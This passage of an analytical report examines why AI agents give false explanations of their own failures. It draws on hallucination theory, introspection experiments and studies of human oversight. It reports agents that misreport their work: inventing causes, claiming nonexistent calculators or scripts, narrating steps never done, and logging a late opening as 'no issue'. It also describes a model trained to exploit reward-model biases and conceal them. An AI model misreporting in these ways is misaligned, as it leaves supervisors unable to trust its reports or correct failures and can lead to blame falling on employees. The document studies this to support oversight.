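Their argument begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They prove that a model which does this well will still produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They derive results of this kind by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging whether statements are valid:

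error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The judging task mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts. |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A model that has never seen a person's birthday will misjudge about half of the proposed dates, so by this formula it will be wrong nearly every time it states that birthday.

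A model's training text does not contain the reason a particular shop stood empty last Saturday. If the context window doesn't either, the model can only guess or decline to answer, as it would for a birthday it never saw in training. This extends an argument by Kalai and colleagues, who write about factual questions and do not discuss agents' excuses.

Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues accept that this training reduces some kinds of falsehood. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining, so a model that maximises its score will always guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, although its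 scoring guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose the shop agent's best guess about Saturday has a 20% chance of being right. Under the usual scoring, guessing earns 0.2 points on average. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point and guessing loses 0.6 points on average, so the agent scores higher by admitting that it doesn't know.

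One of the nine tests, SWE-bench, is closer to the work of an agent. The model has to repair software, and its score depends only on whether the repair passes a set of automatic tests. A model that fails gets the same score whether it explains the failure accurately or invents a reason.

Human preferences can also encourage false explanations. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model inherits this bias.

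*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such a reward model can score a plausible invention higher than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of the research that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. An agent whose owner asks "was somebody off?" may say yes for that reason alone.

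Anthropic researchers gave Claude a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5. Claude could not easily calculate the cosine, and the researchers mentioned that the user had worked out the final answer by hand as 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 internally, got 0.8, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude's written steps led to that one instead. Their method could not show why Claude used the hint, so sycophancy is a likely but unproven cause.

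Other findings suggest that training does not simply make models guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they have some usable information about their own uncertainty. Anthropic found that a group of features makes Claude say by default that it lacks information, unless features that respond to familiar subjects suppress them. Claude declined to name the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, but when the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it claimed that he played chess.

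Claude can make the same error without any interference when it recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. Something similar could happen when an agent explains its own failure. The agent recognises the shop, the two employees and the Saturday from its context window, and this familiarity might suppress "I don't know" even though the context doesn't contain the reason for the failure. Anthropic did not test this on agents, so it remains a conjecture.

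If an explanation is sycophantic, it will tend to follow the owner's suggestions. An agent that blames the calendar when she mentions the calendar, and staff leave when she mentions leave, is probably agreeing with her. But this inference holds only if she suggests a cause without adding evidence for it. Luna's move from a warning to dismissal is ambiguous because the manager's account of offline conversations gave Luna new information as well as a hint about what the manager wanted.

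### The agent draws the wrong conclusion

An agent may also investigate a failure and get the cause wrong. It sees a symptom that several faults could produce, settles on one, and writes that down as a finding. The finding stays in its context window, and when the supervisor later asks for an explanation, the agent repeats it as fact.

METR's 2023 tests recorded early examples. Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to each of four agents, which ran on GPT-4 and an early Claude model. They reported that the agents frequently misattributed errors, for instance by concluding that their credentials were invalid when the real problem was a mistake in the code or missing software. One agent failed a task that required a phone call through Twilio, a service that lets programs place calls, after wrongly deciding that its credentials were invalid. Two of the other agents completed the task. The report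 does not count the misattributions, but it notes that agents recovered from mistakes more often when the error message was informative, so the misattributions are partly due to the evidence that agents receive.

Models can also defend a wrong conclusion persuasively. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a short question: if Alice has four sisters and one brother, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is five, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4 answered each version of the question 60 times. It was almost never right with these numbers, but almost always right when Alice had one sister and four brothers. Models did well on control questions about the same kind of family, such as how many girls there were in total, so reading and arithmetic didn't cause the errors.

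The wrong answers often came with plausible reasoning and an overconfident tone. When Nezhurina and colleagues urged the models to check their work, the models often failed to find the mistake. The explanations were about puzzles, not the models' own failures, but the result suggests that supervisors can't rely on asking an agent "are you sure?" to reveal its mistakes.

Models that reason at length before answering avoid some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues report that in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts letters by spelling out the word. But on the Alice problem, a later revision of Nezhurina and colleagues' paper found that the performance of R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini still varied strongly between versions of the question. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so their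 error rates cannot be applied to the agents of 2026.

Pressure to stay consistent may make a model more likely to continue with a wrong diagnosis. Anthropic found that once Claude has begun a sentence, features that promote grammar and coherence push it to finish. In one test, a user tricked the model into starting an answer it should have refused, and it refused only when it reached a new sentence. A model that begins an explanation with "The roster was empty because the calendar" might likewise complete the sentence with a false cause.

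Misdiagnosis is hard to distinguish from an excuse supported by a cited message, because an agent can name a cause first and find a message to support it afterwards. The order of events in the trace helps distinguish them. Misdiagnosis is more likely if the agent opened the message before naming the cause and the message fits that cause. If the agent named the cause before opening the message, the message played no part in its choice.

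### The model holds the true cause and gives another

A supervisor can't show concealment just by finding the true cause in the model's context window, because the model may have failed to use it. A chain of thought that states the truth before a false answer is better evidence. For example, one agent noted that it had no names for a pricing team and then supplied four names.

An agent's actions can also reveal that it knew the real cause of a failure. Suppose the shop agent tells the owner that both employees had time off, a minute after writing itself a reminder to stop leaving the roster blank. The reminder shows that the agent had already identified the blank roster as the cause. The strongest evidence would be a representation of the true cause inside the model, if researchers could find it and show that it influenced the behaviour in question.

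Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit known biases in reward models, and penalised it for mentioning them. As a result, it often ended poems with an unrequested verse about the poem itself. The model tended not to reveal its goal when asked directly. But an internal feature representing the biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, and in only one of 100 when they presented the same text outside a conversation. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%.

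In this experiment, the researchers showed that the model contained the cause of an unwanted behaviour and did not disclose it. But they had trained the model not to disclose it, so the experiment cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary agents conceal the causes of their failures.

With ordinary models, researchers can more easily show that a report is false than that the model had the correct information. In another version of the cosine problem, without the hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, though their method could have missed one. They classed this as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. In 2025, Andon Labs and Transluce recorded similar claims about scripts and code runs that did not exist. METR had seen a cruder form in 2023, when one agent narrated the steps of a task without carrying them out.

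The explanation for an inaccurate log entry can depend on when the agent wrote it, as a case from July 2026 shows. According to News Anyway, an employee told Luna that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the incident as "no issue". If Luna made the entry when the first message arrived, it was lenient about a 30-minute delay and never updated the record. If it made the entry after the shop had opened, with the opening time in its context window, it left out a failure it had information about.

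Even the second version would not prove concealment, because Luna may have classed a 91-minute delay as unimportant. News Anyway does not give the time of the entry. Either way, an owner who reads only the log will not learn that the shop opened late.

The main objection to accusing an agent of concealment is that a simpler cause could usually have produced the same false explanation. The accusation is stronger if the agent gives the true cause of the failure in its private notes and a false one to its supervisor, especially if it does so repeatedly and the false version always makes the agent look better.

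### How the causes combine

Several causes may contribute to one false explanation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the real cause has dropped out of the shop agent's context window in 50% of its failures. In 80% of those cases, the agent answers without searching its files. It then gives a reason 90% of the time and otherwise admits ignorance, and 75% of its reasons are wrong. The agent therefore explains 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 27% of its failures falsely in this way. If training made it admit ignorance half the time, the figure would fall to 15%. If better notes instead halved how often the real cause drops out of the context window, the figure would fall to 13.5%.

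Searching the files does not always help, because the agent may misread the employees' messages about leave, as in the earlier example of misdiagnosis. If it saves the mistaken conclusion in its notes and the owner later asks "was it the leave again?", the question gives the agent another reason to repeat that conclusion.

Lost context, borrowed excuses, rewards for guessing and faulty reasoning can all lead a model to write "both employees had time off" when it has no information to the contrary, even if it does not intend to deceive.

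## How much models can report about their own decisions

After the cause of a failure has dropped out of the text an agent can read, traces of it may remain in the agent's internal states, at least until compaction. Researchers disagree about whether a supervisor can get at these traces by asking the agent. Sceptics hold that a model's account of itself is plausible text with no special authority, so asking is a mistake. Others hold that models have limited and uneven introspective access, which experiments can measure and training can perhaps improve.

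### The dispute over asking

One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* argues that asking a chatbot about itself starts "a creative writing exercise". It describes a chatbot as only "a very sophisticated text prediction machine", without the coherent personality that people tend to assume they can explore by talking to it. On this view, asking a more detailed question only adds detail to the story.

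Even people who sell these systems sometimes agree. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, wrote after Grok was suspended that it "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool*. But a suspension happens outside the model, so Grok's processing need not contain the reason. His remark therefore doesn't settle what a model can report about a decision it made itself.

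In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, takes the other side. He concludes from experiments on the company's Claude models that they have some awareness of their own internal states, though he calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent". He accepts that models often make up claims about themselves and that failures of introspection are the norm, so the two sides agree about most answers but disagree about whether an answer ever depends on what happened inside the model.

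A small calculation shows why this matters to the shop owner. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that staff leave explains the empty Saturday, and the agent then blames leave. If it blames leave 80% of the time when leave was the cause and 40% of the time when it wasn't, the probability rises to:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46%

If the agent blames leave 40% of the time whatever the actual cause, she learns nothing from its answer, and her estimate that leave was the cause stays at 30%. Sceptics in effect claim that the agent's answer does not vary with the cause.

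An agent's answer can also vary with the cause because the agent has reread its messages, but a colleague could read the same messages. The owner learns more by asking the agent itself only if it has introspective access to its own decisions.

Experiments on the subject address three questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent switched from the roster to a supplier's invoice and never went back. The first question is whether the model's internal states contain any information about that switch. The second is whether the model can put that information into words. The third is whether it does so when the owner asks what went wrong, since a model that can report the switch in a laboratory test may still answer "both employees had time off".

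### Information that a model holds and does not report

For simple facts, there is strong evidence that models hold information they don't mention. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four small models arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions, the researchers replaced the model's answer to an early step with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue.

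They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token), to detect the altered conversations. They scored the probe by the probability that it ranks a random altered conversation above a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe for each model scored at least 0.985. Probes scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from their training data, so they were not relying only on features of particular errors.

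The models' text gave no sign of this. None of the four models hedged in any of its 258 conversations, though one hedged in about 2% when Goel and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode. When the researchers required a confidence score, the models used only two values and were wrong about equally often with either. This last result deserves less weight because the paper gives no rates for it.

The rest of the data make it doubtful that the models knew about the error and kept quiet. The probe could not predict which altered conversations would end in a wrong answer (its scores were between 0.47 and 0.53). When the model redid the altered step, the probe flagged about a third of the conversations instead of nearly all of them, but accuracy did not improve. The probe may therefore be detecting a signal that the model makes little use of, and Goel and colleagues claim only that the signal can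 be decoded. The models were also poor at the task, solving 23% to 31% of the problems even without an inserted error.

For the same reason, finding the blank roster represented in the shop agent's activations would not be enough to show concealment.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related mismatch between an agent's actions and its answers. The agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. In three cases that the researchers examined closely, it tried to walk into a wall, but when they asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the direction was blocked.

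Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and Okcu and colleagues point out that a separate question may bring out information the model never used when it moved. For a broader measure, they took 3,194 moves and used probes to estimate what the agent believed about its position, the key and the door. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each state of the grid. The belief-action gap is then:

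gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it made

Both expected values use the agent's estimated beliefs, so a large gap means that the agent made a poor move given those beliefs. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after the agent had reasoned. The probes identified the agent's exact position in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and only 13.1% afterwards, so the improvement did not come from a more accurate representation of the grid. But these estimates are rough, since the inferred values predicted 29% of the moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

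In the wall cases, the model could state the fact it should have acted on, but that doesn't explain why it failed to act. A shop agent may likewise report correctly that the Saturday roster is blank and have no information about why it didn't fill it.

### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested for introspective access by comparing a model with an outside observer. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of how the first one behaved. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). This suggests that the first model had information the records did not contain.

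The advantage disappeared in some tests. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, learned to predict its own sycophantic behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o learned to predict Llama's with 76.5%. Self-prediction also failed for longer responses, such as a film review. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulating its answer internally, which would work for one word but not for several paragraphs. If they are right, the method would be little help to an agent that has to account for a week of work.

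*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises an objection to this design. A model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two were trained on different data. A fairer comparison is with a model that has nearly identical knowledge. The study applied that standard to models without any special training, asking them about language and comparing their answers with the probabilities they assign to text. A model that judges a sentence ungrammatical should also find it improbable. According to the survey, the models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) gives a similar summary of the finding, attributing most of the apparent advantage to similarity between models.

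The same reasoning applies to a model's reports about its settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. A model that writes a wild sentence may guess that its temperature was high, but anyone who read the sentence could guess that too. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore compares a model's guess about itself with the guess of a different model that sees the same prompt and sentence. The first model's report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than the other model's guess.

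Some of the better evidence that models can report accurately on themselves involves preferences they acquired in training. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option. An agent trained this way might, for example, weigh a supplier's price three times as heavily as its delivery time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), who are otherwise critical of claims about introspection, write in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models reported their weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge of how people choose.

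Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them. Training can store a lasting preference in a model's weights, but not the model's reason for skipping the roster on one particular Friday. An agent may therefore report its general preferences more reliably than its reasons for a single action, including a failure.

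### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's experiments come closer to testing reports about a single moment. He sets four conditions for a model to count as aware of an internal state. The model's description of the state must be accurate. The description must also depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. This influence must run inside the model, not through text that the model has written and can read back. Finally, the model must register the state before describing it, rather than just producing whatever word the state makes likely. He has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

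A shop agent that rereads its Friday note and reports a blank roster would fail the condition about internal influence, since anyone could read the note. Lindsey grants that such self-knowledge still has practical value.

Lindsey plants a concept in a model's activations so that he knows what the model should report. In one example, he recorded Claude's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a comparable ordinary text. The difference is a pattern that represents "all caps". He told Claude that thoughts might be injected, then added this pattern to its activations while it answered whether it detected one. Claude replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

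Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey chose the right layer and strength, and other Claude models did so less often. Even a correct report might include invented details. Claude also described the injected thought as overly intense, for example, but Lindsey can confirm only that it detected the injection and named the concept.

In another test, which resembles a supervisor asking "did you mean to do that?", Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. On the next turn, Claude called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to Claude's activations from before the word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. He concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it was responsible for an output.

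If so, this is some of the most relevant evidence that a model can use more than the visible text when it explains its past behaviour. It also shows that such access can mislead, because Claude claimed an intention that a researcher had inserted. The method resembles switching the photographs in the choice blindness experiment, except that the researcher altered the internal record instead of the visible evidence.

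Singh and colleagues argue that detecting an injected concept may require much less than introspection. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an injected concept is also unusual, so a model that detects only that something is unusual would get the same score. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to make a concept prominent, for instance by telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject.

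Two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, detecting a fair share of the injections with few false alarms. But they also classified the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues add that if detecting injections proved introspection, Llama would be considerably better at introspection than Claude.

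Lindsey's models also named the concept, which they could not have done from a vague sense of oddness alone. But planting a concept makes the related word more likely, so a model that detects something odd and then picks the most likely word could both report the oddness and name the concept correctly. As evidence against this explanation, Lindsey found that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while reporting a different concept that he had planted over the same words. Singh and colleagues could not run their version of the experiment on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its activations, and they do not claim that models lack introspection.

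Singh and colleagues found a simpler flaw in another group of experiments, in which models learn to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input matched the models' accuracy, so the task didn't require access to internal states. When they changed the labels so that they could no longer be predicted from the input's meaning, a model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

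The part of this dispute about what introspection is matters little to a supervisor. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as its own states, but a supervisor needs only a report that changes when the real cause changes. The detection rate for concepts that an experimenter had deliberately planted was 20% under the best settings, which gives her little reason to expect such a report when a model explains an ordinary failure.

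### What reasoning written beforehand can show

Many agents write a chain of thought before they act, so this reasoning can influence the action, unlike a later explanation. But the chain of thought may still leave out factors that affected the decision. In an early demonstration, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models questions along with a hidden influence that biased their answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models generally rationalised their choices and did not mention the bias.

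In the grid experiments, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent clearly stated its chosen move in the text, and in nearly all of them its preference had settled before that statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. A statement such as "so I should go left" therefore usually describes a choice the model had already made.

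Correcting a mistake about the grid also did not explain most of the agent's changes of preferred move. Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 of these changes and checked the model's answers to six factual questions before and after each one. At least one answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases.

The text did influence the choice, though. When the researchers gave the agent part of its reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Adding a single sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct changed the preferred move every time if the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even if the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

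These results come from one small model and from sentences that researchers inserted. They suggest that a false statement in an agent's reasoning can change what the agent does, so it is a good place to look for the cause of a failure. If the shop agent wrote "the roster is already complete" on Friday, the owner has reason to suspect that this sentence contributed to the failure. The owner can learn much less from a chain of thought with no errors, because the cause may never have appeared in the text.

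### Six models that learned they were wrong

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested what models write when someone reveals their mistakes and asks for an explanation. Three people had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand, for extra credit on a college biology exam. A 17-year-old boy wrote formally that happiness has numerous interpretations and that he was unsure whether he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote about feeling at home and having a roof over her head, and a 45-year-old man wanted season tickets for ice hockey.

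Lee, an independent researcher, used these texts because the writing in each contradicts the stereotype of its writer's age. Six models had to match the three answers to the three writers and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. In some sessions the models saw only the answers. In others Lee added a line of context, such as that the answers came from a community-college exam, or asked for an open-ended estimate of age instead of a match. The analysis covers 1,075 sessions from July 2026.

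In 603 of the matching sessions, Lee then disclosed the correct ages and asked the model why it had made its choices. She searched the explanations for set patterns of words. One pattern matched external blame, such as calling the text misleading or standing by the original reasoning. Another matched any word beginning with "stereotyp". The table gives accuracy and confidence for the sessions without added context, where guessing would be right a third of the time, and the counts from the explanations.

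| Model | Correct matches | Mean confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes | Explanations with external blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 | 3 |

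DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations. In the passages Lee read, it used the word "stereotype" about its own reasoning, for example when it wrote that it had taken enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Yet it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models, and it assigned the boy's answer to an adult in 90% of the sessions without added context. Lee concludes that how well a model diagnoses its own errors does not indicate how good its judgement is.

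That conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often, at 19% of explanations for Claude and Gemini against 2% for GPT-4o. Fluent self-criticism therefore doesn't reliably indicate either high or low accuracy. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek couldn't carry its admissions into later ones, and Lee doesn't claim that it failed to learn from them. She proposes repeating the task in the same session after the disclosure to see whether the diagnosis makes a difference.

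Only four of the 603 explanations blamed something external, but the models were in a very different situation from the agents that blamed colleagues and tools. Lee stated the correct answer before asking, and the models had no colleagues or tools to blame. In 83 of the 219 sessions without added context, they had matched all three answers correctly, so they had nothing to excuse. The count therefore doesn't show how often an agent blames others when its supervisor doesn't yet know what happened.

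The study also cannot show whether the explanations were true. "I relied on a stereotype" is a plausible reason for mistaking formal writing for an adult's, but a model could give that reason without any access to how it made the decision. Lee did control one cause of errors. When she mentioned the community-college exam, Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. A faithful explanation of some of those errors would have included that mention, but she did not design her word patterns to detect it.

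The models' confidence was no better as a warning. Claude's confidence rose slightly with accuracy, but Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were on average more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the answers in 15 sessions, sometimes on the grounds that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text, and a supervisor would want more refusals like these.

Lee describes the work as a case study of three texts on one topic, and no second reader checked the coding. She also discloses that the AI tools she used for the analysis invented a quotation and silently altered an answer key, errors she caught by hand.

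### From short tests to long tasks

None of these experiments requires an agent to explain something it failed to do over several days. Goel and colleagues' problems take at most four steps. At each move, the agent in the grid sees the current position but no record of earlier ones. Lindsey questions his models within a short exchange. Lee's models still have the three texts and their own answers in the context window when they explain themselves.

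Long tasks could make self-reports worse, because compaction removes both the text and the internal states computed from it. But an agent with tools can open the log before it answers, which none of the models in these tests could do, so its self-reports could also be better. Researchers could test this directly by planting a known cause, for example by deleting the roster instruction on Wednesday, and asking the agent about the empty shop on Sunday. They would then give an outside reader the same remaining text and the same question, and compare the two answers.

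Without such a test, the sceptics are right that an agent's answer deserves no more authority than a colleague's reading of the same trace. Asking is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and an agent that still has the relevant messages may point to the one that matters. The owner can then read that message herself.

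## What false explanations do to human supervision

A supervisor who acts on an agent's explanation without reading the messages behind it may try to fix a problem that never existed. In the hypothetical shop, the agent left the Saturday roster blank and told the owner that both employees had time off. The harm from that answer depends on what she does next.

### From one wrong answer to the next empty Saturday

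If the owner believes the agent's answer, the obvious fix is to change how the shop grants leave, perhaps by requiring two weeks' notice or stopping both employees from taking the same day off. But the roster instruction would still be missing from the agent's context window, so the agent could leave the next roster blank too.

The wrong repair can also appear to work. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the agent leaves the roster blank on one Saturday in five. If the new leave rule has no effect, the chance of four staffed Saturdays in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. After a month like that, the owner would probably stop looking for the cause.

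The false answer can hurt the employees too. It implies that they left the shop short-staffed, though it doesn't accuse them of misconduct, and the owner may turn down their next leave requests or remember the episode at a pay review. They would struggle to correct her, because they can't see the trace and may never hear what the agent told her. If the agent had blamed the calendar instead, the owner might have complained to its supplier, or switched to a rival product and got the same blank roster.

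An agent that keeps notes may also save the false reason. Suppose it writes "Saturday closure: both employees on leave" in its memory file. A later session has no other information about that day, so the agent treats the note as a record of what happened. Claudius could have done the same with the security meeting it invented. The next time the shop is empty, the agent can cite the note as a precedent. If the owner then searches the notes, the entry will look like independent confirmation, although it comes from the same guess as the original answer. The agent may also act on the note, for instance by offering the two employees fewer Saturday shifts.

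None of the published cases from Andon Labs, Replit or Transluce shows an employer disciplining someone because of an agent's false explanation. The dismissal at Andon Market was based on attendance records, not on Luna's account of its own mistakes. The harm to employees is therefore a prediction about how owners act on explanations they believe.

### Why people accept weak reasons

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some requests came with no reason, some with a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some with an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of everyone using a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The table shows the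 share of people who agreed.

| Reason | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often agree automatically to a small request that comes with any reason, and pay attention to the content only when agreeing takes some effort. If they are right, a supervisor may accept an agent's explanation without examining it, because accepting it takes no effort at the time and checking it does. She may do this even when the mistake will eventually cost her a day's sales.

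The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) points out that each figure for the small favour comes from only 15 or 16 people. Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason and 50% when given an empty one, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 11. A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the original result. People agreed less often when the experimenter didn't want to wait than when the experimenter felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a supervisor know when she is being mindless.

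Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations. A second saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details because the algorithm needed them. A third saw real ones, which described the calculation and the system's certainty.

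Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. With ten people per group, Eiband and colleagues did not test the results statistically, and all the participants had a background in IT.

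Other experiments found the opposite, that poor explanations can make people trust an AI less. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people an AI's prediction and asked them to judge whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the prediction when it came with a plausible explanation that did not reflect how the AI worked than when it came with none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A poor explanation can therefore also lead a supervisor to distrust sound work.

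One possible reason for the difference is how much people could judge for themselves. Spillner and colleagues' participants tended to go with their own intuition about the songs. The shop owner wasn't there on Saturday and has no intuition about the roster to compare with the agent's answer.

Length can also make an explanation more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a language model was to have answered a question correctly. In one experiment, the model gave no rationale, a short one or a long one. People were more confident in answers with short rationales than in answers with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

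The longer explanations did not help participants tell correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no rationale. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure.

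The participants did become less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", and they separated right answers from wrong ones better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The study used older models answering exam and trivia questions, and most participants knew little about the subjects. But the finding on length suggests that in a case like the GPT-5 vending agent's nonexistent checkout script, a supervisor who knew the system less well than Axel might have become more confident with every new detail.

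### What happens when people review an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) directly studied how people supervise an agent. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. The participants had to decide whether to believe the agent's description of its own work, though they didn't ask it to explain a failure.

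In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in at any point. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the affected participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

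Another participant ordered pizza and side dishes. The agent's log recorded three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log. As with Claudius's notes, the agent had written the log itself, and the cart was better evidence than the log.

The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, correctly judging 39% of the wrong results. They correctly judged 65% with a checklist of requirements for the result, shown with the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' written reasons suggest that the design also mattered, because those who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical.

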